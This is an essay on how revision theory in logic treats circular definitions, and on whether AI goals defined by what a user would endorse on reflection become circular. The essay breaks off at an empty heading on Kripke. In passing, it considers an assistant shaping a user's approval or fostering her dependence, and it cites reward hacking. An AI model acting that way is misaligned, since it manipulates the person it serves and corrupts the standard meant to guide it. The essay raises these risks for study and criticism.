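# Revision theory and AI targets defined by what the principal would endorse

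## Endorsement as a target, and the circle it creates

Some proposals define the right behaviour for an AI system as whatever a particular person would approve of after thinking it over. This definition becomes circular when the system's behaviour changes what the person approves of, because the standard then depends on the behaviour it should govern. Revision theory, a theory in philosophical logic, deals with circular definitions. Anil Gupta, Hans Herzberger and Nuel Belnap developed it from 1982 onwards, mainly to understand the concept of truth. A short search found no published application of it to the goals of AI systems, so the connection has to be worked out from scratch.

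The *principal* is the person or group on whose behalf a system acts. *Endorsement* is the principal's considered approval of a behaviour, which can differ from a momentary liking. Someone may enjoy a flattering answer and wish the next morning that the system had been frank. An *endorsement-based target* is a goal of the form "do what your principal would endorse". Because the target is what the principal would endorse, the system need not ask the principal, and mostly acts on a prediction of the answer.

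### Three targets of this kind

An AI could instead follow a written list of values, but the list would have to be right in advance for situations nobody has met yet, and people are often wrong about what they want even in simple cases. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Fred has decided on box A, but his "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky proposes that a very powerful AI should act on the volition of humankind, meaning what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they want to be, insofar as those wishes agree. The motive, according to the reference entry of the same name on the forum LessWrong, is that programming in what we think our desires are would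 not be enough.

Yudkowsky also applies the method to itself. The volition should be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", so a desire counts only if the person would want it to count.

Paul Christiano's approval-directed agents, an idea from the 2010s, are more modest. There is one overseer, Hugh, and one agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. Hugh's ratings are hypothetical, so he can oversee many Arthurs at once, as Arbital's *Approval directed agents* explains. The drawback is that an Arthur who plays chess will make the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be good moves. But nobody has to foresee every case. A later look back at Christiano's work, *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, illustrates this with honesty (IDA was Christiano's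 proposed method for building such agents). The agent would not lie to its supervisors, because they would not want it to, so honesty needs no rule of its own.

The third example, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), is in commercial use. It describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and Anthropic uses it in training them. Most of it concerns other matters, such as safety and honesty, but it uses endorsement to test how far a user may come to rely on Claude: "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection". A user who asks for a working script, for instance, may not want to learn how to write one, and if so, her reliance is acceptable. The reliance may not be acceptable if she has said that she wants to get better at the task herself, or if Claude has good grounds to think that dependence would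 not serve her.

The January text was still the reference point in the autumn. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) describes a September panel at which the law professor Jonathan Zittrain read out the sentence just before the one on reliance. At the same event, Neerav Kingsland of Anthropic said he would not claim that Claude always follows the constitution. Imperfect compliance is a real problem, but it is separate from the circle, which would remain even if a system followed its target perfectly.

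Anthropic generally favours judgement over rules because rules often fail to anticipate a situation and lead to poor results when a system applies them rigidly where they no longer serve their goal. The company concedes that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot, and are harder for manipulators to get around. A fixed rule also has the advantage, relevant here, of staying the same when the user changes.

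### The writing assistant

A hypothetical writing assistant can either rewrite a user's draft or only comment on it. Anthropic's constitution describes a similar case, in which a user asks for better flow in an essay and probably does not want substantive edits to its content, but that case concerns a single request. It is harder to determine which of the two habits the user would endorse as a standing arrangement, and this question creates the circle.

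1. The assistant acts on a view of what the user endorses. In January it predicts, correctly, that she would endorse rewriting, and so it rewrites.
2. The user changes. By April she hands in rougher drafts, because polishing them is no longer her job, and she finds it harder to start a page alone.
3. Her verdict changes. If she thought it over now, she would say that the texts no longer sound like her and that she wants comments only.
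4. The target changes with it. "Do what she would endorse" picked out rewriting in January and picks out commenting in April, although nobody has touched the wording.

The assistant then switches to comments, which takes the process back to its first step. Her skill returns, and she may again be willing to let the assistant do the polishing.

How often and how strongly the second step happens is an empirical question. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) analyses 1.5 million Claude conversations for cases where the AI undermines users' own judgement about their beliefs, values or actions. Christiano also noticed the dependence in a version of his scheme where Arthur learns from ratings that Hugh enters afterwards. He points out that Arthur's forecast of those ratings depends on a forecast of Arthur's own behaviour, because what Hugh does later depends on what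 Arthur does now.

The target is circular if it requires the assistant to do what the user would endorse on reflection as a lasting practice. To judge a lasting practice, she has to take into account what living with it does to her. That depends on what the assistant does, which in turn depends on what she would endorse. The simpler target, "do what she approves of today", involves only ordinary cause and effect. Her verdict on any given day is a fact the assistant can find out, and an assistant with that goal would follow her from one habit to the other.

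### When the dependence matters

Much of this dependence is harmless. Suppose the user's considered approval of rewriting is scored from −10 to +10, with anything above zero counting as endorsement. The score is +7 while the assistant only comments and drops to +4 once the assistant rewrites. Both scores count as endorsement, so the assistant can rewrite without knowing which one currently holds.

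The circle causes trouble only if her approval changes sign depending on what the assistant does. If her approval of rewriting is +3 when the assistant comments and −2 when it rewrites, she endorses rewriting only while the assistant isn't doing it. Yudkowsky described a similar case in 2004, in which a person would not want a banana if she got one but would complain indignantly if she didn't. He called such self-contradiction "muddle". In his view, an AI that met too much muddle combined with unpredictability should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or suspend itself, or shut down, rather than guess.

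The opposite pattern is harder to notice. Suppose the user's approval of rewriting is −2 when the assistant comments and +3 when it rewrites. The user then approves of whichever habit the assistant has, so no complaint will reveal that they would have approved of the other habit too.

The size of the shift has little to do with it. A fall from +9 to +1 leaves the target where it was, while a fall from +1 to −1 overturns it. ("Harmless" here means only that the target still picks out one behaviour. A system that pushes its user's approval from +1 to +9 may be doing something objectionable all the same.)

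### The complaint that a circular definition defines nothing

A circular definition uses the term it defines. The traditional advice is to reject such definitions, because a definition should enable someone who does not yet know what falls under a term to work it out, and a circular one seems to require that knowledge already. Here, to find out whether the user endorses rewriting, we have to picture her life with an assistant that does what she endorses. To picture that, we have to know whether she endorses rewriting. If this objection is sound, the instruction "do what she would endorse" does not set a target.

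The numbers above suggest that the complaint goes too far. The user at +7 and +4 endorses rewriting whether the assistant acts on the assumption that she does or that she doesn't, so the clause gives a definite answer, though it is still circular. For the user at +3 and −2, acting on either assumption makes it false, and for the user at −2 and +3, acting on either makes it true. Whether the clause settles the matter therefore depends on facts about the person, and the complaint is justified only in the last two cases.

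Gupta and Belnap made the general case for circular definitions in *The Revision Theory of Truth* (1993). According to Orilia and Varzi's review, *Truth and Circular Definitions*, the book's basic thesis is that many central concepts, including truth, are circular by nature, so the standard theory of definitions cannot make full sense of them. The book gives such a concept a rule of revision, which takes a provisional assumption about what falls under the term and returns a better one. This replaces a rule of application, which would fix once and for all what falls under the term. Circularity then leads to no contradiction, though it can make some uses of the term "vacuous" at worst.

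It is less clear whether that is good enough for an AI target. A logician can simply record that a sentence gets no settled verdict, but the writing assistant must do something with the draft it has been given.

### Three responses

The bluntest response is to tie the target to one fixed earlier judgement. For example, the user gives her verdict in January, before her first session, and that verdict fixes the target. Later behaviour cannot change it, so the circle is gone. But she gave it before she had tried either habit, and Fred's first verdict was for box A. Asking what someone would endorse on reflection was meant to let learning count, and this response excludes whatever she learns from experience with the assistant. Gentler versions show the user in January what April would look like before asking her, but her earlier judgement still determines the target.

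Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, go further and drop the individual's preferences as the target. They argue that it is unclear what alignment with a person means once her preferences change. They would instead align an assistant with the norms of a good assistant, which everyone affected should negotiate and agree on. This breaks the short loop between one user and one system. But the people who negotiate the norms will also have lived with such systems, so a longer, slower loop may well remain.

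A second response keeps the circle and looks for a *fixed point*, a view of what the user endorses that stays the same after the system acts on it. This is appealing because the assistant can adjust its behaviour until the user has lived with the result and approves of it, and then stop.

Stuart Armstrong described the danger in this kind of stopping rule in the mid-2010s, in *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*. He wrote that several similar problems in designing a benevolent AI have "self-referential convergence criteria". They include AIs that hack their own reward, AIs that build successors unlike themselves, and reflective equilibrium, the philosophical method of adjusting one's principles and particular judgements until they fit. Someone who seeks reflective equilibrium stops when she no longer feels any urge to change her morality. She starts from her original moral intuitions,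 but they play no part in the test for having finished, so she judges her final morality only by its own standards. If the process has gone wrong along the way, the result's only merit will be its stability.

Armstrong's second observation is that random mistakes tend to end the process too early, because it stays in any self-approving state it reaches. His example is a person who tries to reconcile the preservation of human cultures with individual freedom. Dropping one of the two values is easier than balancing them, and the lost value is unlikely to come back. Armstrong offers this as a broad sketch, without a model or an estimate of how often it would happen, but the mechanism readily applies to the writing assistant. A user who has stopped caring whether her prose is her own has no conflict left and endorses rewriting wholeheartedly, so she counts as a greater success under the fixed-point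 test than a user who is still torn.

He lists four kinds of remedy: reduce the errors in the process, specify most of the right values beforehand, stay close to the starting point, or work out what a bad end state looks like and avoid it. All four are still meant to reach an acceptable stable state. Some commenters doubted that such a state exists. One asked whether a state could be both nice and self-referentially stable, and another suggested that people ask what they want the overall process to look like and worry less about its final state.

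The third response, which revision theory makes precise, is also to examine the process. The designer assumes that the user endorses rewriting, works out the verdict the user would reach if the assistant acted on that assumption, uses that verdict as the next assumption, and repeats. The designer then does the same from the opposite assumption. If every run settles on the same answer, the target has a definite content despite the circle. If the answer keeps flipping, or depends on the starting assumption, the target has no definite content on that question, and the designer needs another rule for what the assistant does with the draft.

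## How a revision rule interprets a circular definition

Revision theory began with the liar paradox. Let L be the sentence "L is not true". If L is not true, then its content holds, so L is true. If L is true, then its content holds, so L is not true.

Both halves of this reasoning use the principle, made famous by the logician Alfred Tarski, that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and likewise for every other sentence. Tarski concluded that a language would be inconsistent if it had ordinary logic, its own word for "true" and the means to refer to its own sentences. Herzberger and Gupta independently published another response in 1982. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth*, they aimed to model the liar reasoning, or most of it, rather than block it. Someone who keeps reasoning about L goes from "not true" to "true" and back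 for as long as she continues, and a theory of truth ought to describe this alternation.

Gupta and Belnap's 1993 book treats Tarski's principle as a definition of truth, which Orilia and Varzi write as T 'A' =df A, where A can be any sentence and "=df" marks a definition. The definition is circular because A may itself contain the word "true". Nothing in the revision method is specific to truth, so the book extends it to any term with a circular definition.

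The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on definitions defends circular definitions by comparing the terms they define with "true". Circularly defined terms work normally in many cases and go wrong in others, and "true" goes wrong in the same ways. The entry argues that since truth is plainly a legitimate concept, these terms should be legitimate too. Bertrand Russell drew the opposite conclusion from the paradoxes and banned definitions that involve a vicious circle. Anyone who shares his suspicion, and thinks the liar paradox shows our concept of truth to be defective, can use the same comparison to argue that circularly defined terms are defective too. A better reason to take circular definitions seriously is that some of them demonstrably settle cases.

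### The parts of the rule

A circular definition has the form

Gx =df A(x, G),

where G is the new term and A(x, G) is a condition on x in which G may occur. The entry on definitions uses this example:

Gx =df x is Socrates, or (x is Plato and Gx), or (x is Aristotle and not Gx).

A *ground model* M fixes everything except G. It lists the objects under discussion and gives every other word its ordinary interpretation, so here it fixes who Socrates, Plato and Aristotle are. A *hypothesis* h is a provisional assumption about which objects are G. It gives each object the value 1 (G) or 0 (not G). Neither M nor h alone is enough to evaluate the condition A, but together, as M + h, they interpret every word in it. The *revision rule*, δ, evaluates A for each object d and records the answers as a new hypothesis:

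δ(h)(d) = 1 if A(x, G) is true of d in M + h, and δ(h)(d) = 0 otherwise.

Suppose we start with the hypothesis that everyone is G, including a fourth philosopher, Xenocrates. Socrates meets the condition by being Socrates. Plato meets it because he is G under the hypothesis. Aristotle fails because he would have to be not-G to meet it, and Xenocrates fails because the condition doesn't cover him. The revised hypothesis is therefore {Socrates, Plato}. A second application of δ gives {Socrates, Plato, Aristotle}, a third gives {Socrates, Plato} again, and the two sets alternate from then on.

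Now suppose only Xenocrates is G. The results are {Socrates, Aristotle}, {Socrates}, {Socrates, Aristotle} and so on. Each of these series is a *revision sequence*, in which applying δ to each hypothesis gives the next.

From the first revision onward, Socrates satisfies the definition and Xenocrates does not, whatever the starting hypothesis. The definition therefore settles these two cases even though it is circular. It does not settle the case of Plato, who keeps whatever value the starting hypothesis gave him, or that of Aristotle, whose value changes at every revision.

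A revised hypothesis must be at least as good as the old one, but it need not be better. Aristotle's case requires this weaker wording because neither of his two values improves on the other.

Ordinary definitions fit the same scheme. If G does not occur in the condition, δ returns the same answer for every hypothesis h, so one revision settles which things are G.

### Why "=df" is not "if and only if"

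With the ordinary "if and only if", both sides are evaluated under the same hypothesis. If the definition above meant that x is G if and only if A(x, G), both sides would have to agree for every object under some hypothesis h, which happens exactly when δ(h) = h. No hypothesis can meet this condition, because Aristotle would have to be G if and only if he is not G.

Gupta and Belnap's "=df" links one stage of revision to the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Definitions* gives the two inference rules. If the defining condition holds of an object at stage j, one may infer that the object is G at stage j + 1. If the object is G at stage j + 1, one may infer that the condition held of it at stage j. So if Aristotle is not G at stage 4, he is G at stage 5 and not G at stage 6. He is never both at the same stage, so no contradiction arises. The same goes for L, which is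 true at one stage and not true at the next.

However, every such result is hypothetical. "Aristotle is G" holds at stage 5 only given what the reasoner assumed at stage 4, and ultimately given the start. To assert a result outright, the reasoner has to show that it does not depend on the start. "Plato is G" depends on the start and "Socrates is G" does not, but a reasoner who tried only one start would miss this difference because both would look equally steady.

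This is why Gupta and Belnap give such terms a rule of revision instead of a rule of application. A fixed list of the things that are G would have to include or exclude Plato, and neither the definition nor the facts about the four men give a reason to do either. They take the term's meaning in a given situation to be the revision rule, which the definition and the ground model fix completely, with no arbitrary choice about Plato. The rule also distinguishes Plato from Aristotle, which labeling both "undefined" would not do.

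Aladdin Yaqūb, whose book on revision theory also appeared in 1993, disputed the first of these points. He argued that revision cannot begin until someone posits an initial list, and concluded that the ordinary facts alone do not determine which sentences are true. He is right that each sequence needs an initial list, but Gupta and Belnap never have to choose one, because they consider all of them and apply the same rule to each.

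### Four small examples

Sentences about each other's truth make convenient test cases because there are few hypotheses to try. Löwe's *Revision Forever!* works through several. The sentences replace the philosophers, and "true" replaces G. In the tables below, 1 means true and 0 means false.

The first two examples are the liar, a sentence L that reads "L is not true", and the truth-teller, a sentence K that reads "K is true".

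| Sentence | Start | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Liar | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Truth-teller | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Truth-teller | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A *fixed point* is a hypothesis that the revision rule returns unchanged, so that δ(h) = h. The truth-teller has two fixed points, 0 and 1. The liar has none, and its value repeats every two stages. Aristotle's case was an instance of the liar, and Plato's was an instance of the truth-teller.

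A verdict on a particular item is *stable* in a revision sequence if it keeps the same value from some stage onward. The truth-teller has a stable verdict in both of its sequences, but the verdicts disagree. (Löwe also uses "stable" for whole hypotheses, and a stable hypothesis in his sense is the same thing as a fixed point.)

The nested mix is a liar paradox made of two sentences. P reads "Q is false", and Q reads "P is true". A hypothesis has two digits, P's value and then Q's, so 10 means that P is true and Q is false. Each revision sets P to the opposite of Q's old value and sets Q to P's old value.

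| Start | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 10 | 11 | 01 | 00 |
| 10 | 11 | 01 | 00 | 10 |
| 11 | 01 | 00 | 10 | 11 |
| 01 | 00 | 10 | 11 | 01 |

There is again no fixed point, but the period is now four. Each sentence keeps its value for two stages before it changes, so someone who checked P at only two consecutive stages could think it had settled.

A hypothesis is *recurring* if it keeps returning in some revision sequence, however far the sequence runs. All four hypotheses of the nested mix and both hypotheses of the liar are recurring. Fixed points are also recurring, since a sequence that starts at one never leaves it.

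Löwe's hemi-tautology also has two sentences. P reads "At least one of P and Q is false", and Q reads "P and Q are both false".

| Start | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 11 | 00 | 11 | 00 |
| 01 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 11 | 00 | 11 | 00 | 11 |

This time there is exactly one fixed point, 10, but a sequence that starts at 00 or 11 never reaches it. If both sentences are false, both of their conditions hold, so both become true. Neither condition then holds, so both become false again. The recurring hypotheses are 10, 00 and 11, and only 01 disappears permanently.

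### One consistent answer, but no settled verdict

A *categorical* verdict is one that becomes stable with the same value in every revision sequence, whatever the starting hypothesis. None of the four examples has one. This is hardly surprising for the liar and the nested mix, and it seems right for the truth-teller, because nothing favours either answer. It is harder to accept for the hemi-tautology, because ordinary reasoning finds the answer 10 (P true, Q false) without much trouble. If Q were true, both sentences would be false, including Q itself, so Q must be false. At least one of the two sentences is therefore false, which makes P true.

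Löwe reports that Roy Cook considered the missing verdict a failure of revision theory. His complaint has force, but the ordinary argument gets its result by moving back and forth between a sentence and that sentence's truth under a single assumption, which "if and only if" permits and "=df" does not. Orilia and Varzi make this diagnosis of a similar example from the book by Gupta and Belnap, who had already noticed the problem. The question is therefore whether a sentence has a value because it is the only one that passes the "if and only if" test, even though revision from some starting points never reaches it. Gupta and Belnap also describe a stricter condition on infinitely long sequences that would restore 10.

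Löwe prefers not to reduce the sequences to a single list of verdicts. On his view, the patterns themselves are the analysis, and the fact that 10 is the only fixed point is enough to explain why people settle on it. This works well for understanding an intuition, but it is less useful to someone who needs a verdict to act on, because the fixed point and the pair 00 and 11 are competing descriptions of where the process ends up.

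The pair's alternation between 00 and 11 also depends on revision theory revising both sentences at once, using the same old hypothesis. If one revises them in turn instead, each with the other's latest value, the alternation disappears. From 00, revising P gives 10, and revising Q then leaves it there. From 11, revising P gives 01, revising Q gives 00, and revising P again gives 10. Taking turns does not stabilize the liar, which has only one sentence to revise, and it cannot create a fixed point where there is none.

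Gupta's *Finite Circular Definitions* gives an example in which a single fixed point does settle which objects are G. The definition concerns two objects, a and b. Any hypothesis on which at least one of them is G leads to the hypothesis that a alone is G, and the hypothesis that neither is G leads to the hypothesis that b alone is G. In the two-digit notation, with a's value first, 00 leads to 01 and then to 10, while 01 and 11 lead to 10 directly. As in the hemi-tautology, the only fixed point is 10, but here every sequence reaches it within two revisions, so "a is G" and "b is not G" are both categorical.

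Sentences about truth can also behave this well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three that refer to one another: P, "Q is true or R is true"; Q, "P is true"; and R, "P is not true". Starting from 000, where all three are assumed false, the sequence runs 001, 101, 110 and then stays at 110. The other seven starts also reach 110 within three revisions, so P and Q are categorically true and R is categorically false, even though none of the three can be evaluated without the others.

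A sentence can have a categorical verdict even when the sentences it refers to have none. Löwe takes two sentences, P and Q, each of which reads "the other is false". He adds R, "exactly one of P and Q is true", and S, "exactly one of P, Q and R is true". The recurring hypotheses are 0110, 1010, 1100 and 0000. They assign different values to P, Q and R, but all make S false. The intuitive argument also makes S false: exactly one of P and Q must be true, so R is true as well, and two of the three sentences are true. Revision theory does not certify this argument, because R is false in 1100 and 0000 and therefore is not categorically true.

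Logical truths are more contentious. "L is true or L is not true" holds on every hypothesis, so it is categorically true even though neither half is. By the same reasoning, "she endorses rewriting or she does not" would be categorically true of a user who stops endorsing it whenever the assistant acts on her endorsement. Orilia and Varzi recall Stephen Yablo's objection that early versions of the theory assume one of the hypotheses must be correct. A defender can reply that the theory's purpose is to preserve classical logic. Either way, the writing assistant cannot use such a verdict to decide what to do with the draft.

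### Why a finite process must settle or cycle

A single yes-or-no question has only four possible revision rules. One always returns 1 and another always returns 0, whatever the hypothesis. The third copies the hypothesis, like the truth-teller, and the fourth reverses it, like the liar. The user in the earlier example approved of rewriting at both +7 and +4, so her rule is the one that always returns 1, and her endorsement of rewriting is categorical.

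With two yes-or-no questions there are four hypotheses and 256 possible rules, since each hypothesis can lead to any of the four. Under any of these rules, repeated revision eventually enters a cycle, and the same is true for any finite number of questions. With n questions there are 2ⁿ hypotheses. A sequence of 2ⁿ revisions contains 2ⁿ + 1 hypotheses, counting the start, so at least one hypothesis must occur twice, say at stage i and again at stage j. Because δ always gives the same output for the same input, stage j + 1 is the same as stage i + 1, stage j + 2 is the same as stage i + 2, and so on forever. A cycle of length one is a fixed point.

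Every sequence on a finite set of hypotheses therefore ends in a fixed point or a longer cycle, and the recurring hypotheses are exactly the ones on these cycles. Gupta calls them "reflexive", because some number of revisions brings each of them back to itself. To test whether the verdict on an item is categorical, one can follow the revisions from every starting hypothesis until a hypothesis repeats, collect the hypotheses on the cycles, and check whether they all agree on the item. A hypothesis that occurs only on the way into a cycle, like 01 in the hemi-tautology, does not affect the result.

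Bolander (2006) similarly writes, in *An introduction to Bolander, Hendricks, Pedersen (eds.): Self-Reference*, that revision rules cannot in general be expected to have fixed points, so understanding what a circular definition defines requires looking for periodic patterns.

The argument assumes that the rule stays the same throughout and that its output depends only on the current hypothesis. If the ground model changes between revisions, a hypothesis can recur and be revised into a different one the second time. Even when every sequence is guaranteed to end in a cycle, checking them all can take a lot of computation, because ten yes-or-no questions give 1,024 starting hypotheses and thirty give more than a billion.

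With infinitely many objects, a sequence need not repeat. Gupta gives a definition for the natural numbers whose sequence begins with the empty set and continues {0}, {0, 1}, {0, 1, 2} and so on, never returning to an earlier hypothesis. The general theory handles such cases by continuing the sequence beyond all its finite stages. Many simple definitions don't need this. Gupta reports a theorem by Maricarmen Martinez that a circular definition of a one-place term always has a finite revision process if, apart from logical vocabulary and the term itself, it uses only names and other one-place terms. The definition about Socrates, Plato and Aristotle is one of these, and its sequences would begin to repeat after a few stages even if the ground model contained infinitely many other people.

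## Limit stages, rival systems and Kripke's alternative

With infinitely many objects, revision can run through every finite stage and still give the wrong answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows this with an infinite chain of sentences. A₀ is a logical truth, A₁ reads "A₀ is true", A₂ reads "A₁ is true", and so on. Another sentence, B, reads "every sentence in the chain is true". Intuitively, all of these sentences are true. The table starts from the hypothesis that they are all false.

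| Sentence | Start | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | … | Stage ω | Stage ω+1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₀ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … | 1 | 1 |
| A₁ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | … | 1 | 1 |
| A₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | … | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | … | 0 | 1 |

Every sentence in the chain eventually becomes true and stays true. But at any finite stage the sentences further along are still false, so B is false too. If revision ended with the finite stages, B would be stably false.

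Logicians therefore add a stage, ω (omega), that comes after all the finite ones. It is a *limit stage*, meaning that infinitely many stages precede it and none of them is the last. The revision rule works on the immediately preceding hypothesis, so it cannot produce the hypothesis for a limit stage. Instead, every verdict that has settled by then keeps its value. At ω the whole chain is true, but B is still false, as it was at every finite stage. Applying the revision rule again makes B true at stage ω+1, and it stays true.

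The sequence continues through ω+2, ω+3 and so on to a second limit stage, ω×2, then a third, without end. A limit stage is a mathematical way to record where the earlier stages were heading, so nobody has to carry out infinitely many revisions.

### Verdicts that have not settled

The liar's value changes at every stage before ω, so it has no settled value to keep at ω. Revision theorists disagree about which value to give such sentences at limit stages. Two liars, L₁ and L₂, illustrate why the choice matters. Each reads "this sentence is not true", and neither mentions the other.

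| Proposal | Value of an unsettled verdict at a limit | "L₁ and L₂ have the same value" |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Belnap (1993) | Either value, chosen freely | Holds forever in some sequences but not in others |
| Herzberger (1982) | False | Holds in every sequence from stage ω onward |
| Gupta (1982) | The value it had at the start | Holds forever if it held at the start, and otherwise never |
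| Yaqūb (1993) | Depends on the values at other limit stages | The rule excludes sequences in which it holds forever |

The two liars are unrelated, so a theory of truth should not certify that they match. Yaqūb complained that free choice admits sequences in which they match forever, which he called an "artifact" of the method. This problem is minor as long as categorical verdicts have to hold in every sequence, because in other sequences the liars don't match. Herzberger's rule is worse because it makes their agreement categorical. Even if the liars began with opposite values, the rule makes both false at ω. They then change together until the next limit, where both become false again.

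Free choice avoids this by favouring neither value, but it allows many sequences from a single starting point. Löwe worries that there are so many systems with slightly different rules, each with its own advantages. He suggests that if revision is fundamental to understanding truth, its answers should not depend on such minor details.

### S*, S# and S#N

Free choice causes a problem of its own, which a small definition brings out. Let H apply to the numbers 0 and 1 as follows:

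Hx =df x is 0 or 1, and neither 0 nor 1 is H.

If the hypothesis is that neither 0 nor 1 is H, revision makes both H. Otherwise, it makes neither H. After a single revision the two numbers always agree, so "0 is H if and only if 1 is H" ought to be a safe verdict.

At a limit stage, however, both values are unsettled, and free choice allows 01. The next revision removes it, but it may come back at the following limit, and at every limit after that. So 01 counts as a recurring hypothesis, although it lies on no cycle. (Recurring hypotheses and hypotheses on cycles coincide only for sequences that have no limit stages.)

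Gupta and Belnap's system S* accepts a sentence as categorically true if it is true on all recurring hypotheses, which amounts to being stably true in every sequence. "0 is H if and only if 1 is H" fails this test because it is false on the recurring hypotheses 01 and 10. Its negation fails too, so the sentence is *pathological* in S*, meaning neither categorically true nor categorically false.

Their system S# requires only *near stability*. A nearly stable verdict may change after a limit stage, but it must return to its usual value within a finite number of stages. Equivalently, if one keeps revising any recurring hypothesis, the verdict must settle after finitely many revisions. After 01, the sequence continues 00, 11, 00, 11, so the two numbers agree from the first revision onward, and the sentence is categorically true in S#.

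S#N is a more recent family of systems, each with a fixed number of further revisions, N, called the *revision strength*. A sentence is categorically true in S#N if it is true on every hypothesis that results from revising a recurring hypothesis N times. S#0 is S*, and S#1 settles the sentence about H. Raising N adds verdicts without removing any.

The extra revisions also allow S# to validate the intuitive principle that the negation of a sentence is true exactly when the sentence is not true, along with the corresponding principles for "and" and "or". The negation principle can fail in S* because free choice at a limit may make a liar and its negation both true. A further revision corrects this. Gupta and Belnap nevertheless left open which system is better.

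Restricting the choices at limits would also work. Catrin Campbell-Moore proposed in 2019 that if all hypotheses from some stage onward belong to a certain set, the hypothesis at the limit should belong to it too. The two numbers always agree in the alternation between 00 and 11, so a rule that applies this requirement to the set of hypotheses in which they agree would never admit 01 at the limit.

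### Verdicts that cannot all hold

The main objection to S# is that some of its verdicts cannot all hold together. Consider a definition for the natural numbers:

Gx =df every number smaller than x is G, and some number is not G.

If we start from the hypothesis that nothing is G, revision gives {0}, {0, 1}, {0, 1, 2} and so on. Every number becomes G at some finite stage and stays G, so all numbers are G at stage ω. The second half of the condition then fails for every number, so nothing is G at ω+1 and the sequence repeats.

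In this sequence, "0 is G" fails only briefly after a limit. Whatever the starting hypothesis, 0 is G from the second revision until the next limit, so "0 is G" is categorically true in S#. So are "1 is G", which may take three revisions to become stably true, and "2 is G", which may take four. In general, "n is G" is categorically true in S# for every number n. But "some number is not G" is also categorically true in S#, because no revision ever yields the hypothesis that all numbers are G.

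Logicians call such a set of sentences *ω-inconsistent*. Every finite subset is consistent, so no contradiction can be derived in finitely many steps, but no choice of which numbers are G makes all the sentences true. One practical drawback is that S# interferes with using the word "true" to affirm many statements at once. Someone who accepts "0 is G", "1 is G" and all the rest may want to say that all of these sentences are true, but in S# that statement is categorically false.

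The trouble also arises for truth, not just for invented terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates near stability with another chain, in which C₀ reads "some sentence in this chain is not true", C₁ reads "C₀ is true", C₂ reads "C₁ is true", and so on. If all of them start as false, they are all true at ω. This makes C₀ false at ω+1, which makes C₁ false at ω+2, by which time C₀ is true again. A single false value moves up the chain and is gone by the next limit. By the standard of near stability, every sentence in the chain is true, including C₀, which is true only if some sentence in the chain is not true.

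S# has this problem because it allows each verdict any finite number of revisions, and no finite number is enough for all of them. S#N uses the same number, N, for every verdict. With N = 5, the verdicts "0 is G" to "3 is G" are categorically true, as is "some number is not G", while "4 is G" is pathological. The accepted sentences are consistent because they are all true together on every hypothesis that five further revisions can produce.

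A drawback of the cut-off is that calling a sentence true takes one more revision than asserting it, so at N = 5 "3 is G" is categorical but "it is true that 3 is G" is not. One suggested remedy is to set each language's N to the smallest number at which S#N agrees with S# about every sentence its speakers use. Assuming they use only finitely many, such a number exists, and they will never encounter the gap. But it is odd that whether a sentence has a verdict should depend on what else people say.

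Gupta accepts ω-inconsistency and has argued that any adequate logic of circular definitions must tolerate it. He argues partly that the natural inference rules, which lead from the condition at one stage to the defined term at the next, already prove every "n is G" if nothing limits the number of stages, and S#N has to limit it. On balance, the objection to S# seems strong for a theory of truth, because people often use the concept of truth to affirm many statements at once.

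### Cook, Kremer and the hemi-tautology

None of the three systems settles the truth values of the hemi-tautology, the pair of sentences for which ordinary reasoning gives exactly one consistent answer, 10. In the journal *Analysis* in 2002 and 2003, Roy Cook and Michael Kremer debated whether this counts against revision theory.

Cook's original example has four sentences, which read "at least one of these four sentences is false", "at least two are false", "at least three are false" and "all four are false". The only consistent assignment makes the first two true and the others false, written 1100. If a hypothesis makes k of the sentences false, revision makes the first k true and the rest false. Only 6 of the 16 possible starting hypotheses make exactly two sentences false, and these reach 1100 in one step. The others end up alternating forever, either between 0000 and 1111 or between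 1000 and 1110. The hemi-tautology is the two-sentence version, and with an odd number of sentences there is no consistent assignment.

Kremer defended the theory against Cook's criticism and warned against trusting ordinary reasoning about sentences that refer to themselves. According to Löwe, neither Kremer nor Cook mentioned that Gupta and Belnap's book discusses the problem. The book restores 10 by adding a stricter condition, that a sequence must be *fully varied*.

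A sequence is fully varied if it contains every hypothesis that the limit rule permits in the long run. When the hemi-tautology alternates between 00 and 11, neither value has settled by stage ω, so free choice permits all four hypotheses. A fully varied sequence must have either 10 or 01 at some limit, and 01 becomes 10 at the next revision. Since 10 is a fixed point, every fully varied sequence ends there, and the first sentence is categorically true. Welch (2003), in *On revision operators*, gives a simpler version of this requirement, which he calls "realistic variance".

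Cook conceded in his reply that a more complex revision rule might give the intuitive answer. But the fully varied sequence reaches that answer only because somebody picks a new hypothesis at a limit stage, since no number of ordinary revisions leads from 00 to 10. Löwe does not need this step, because he takes the patterns as the analysis rather than asking for a single list of verdicts.

### Kripke's three values

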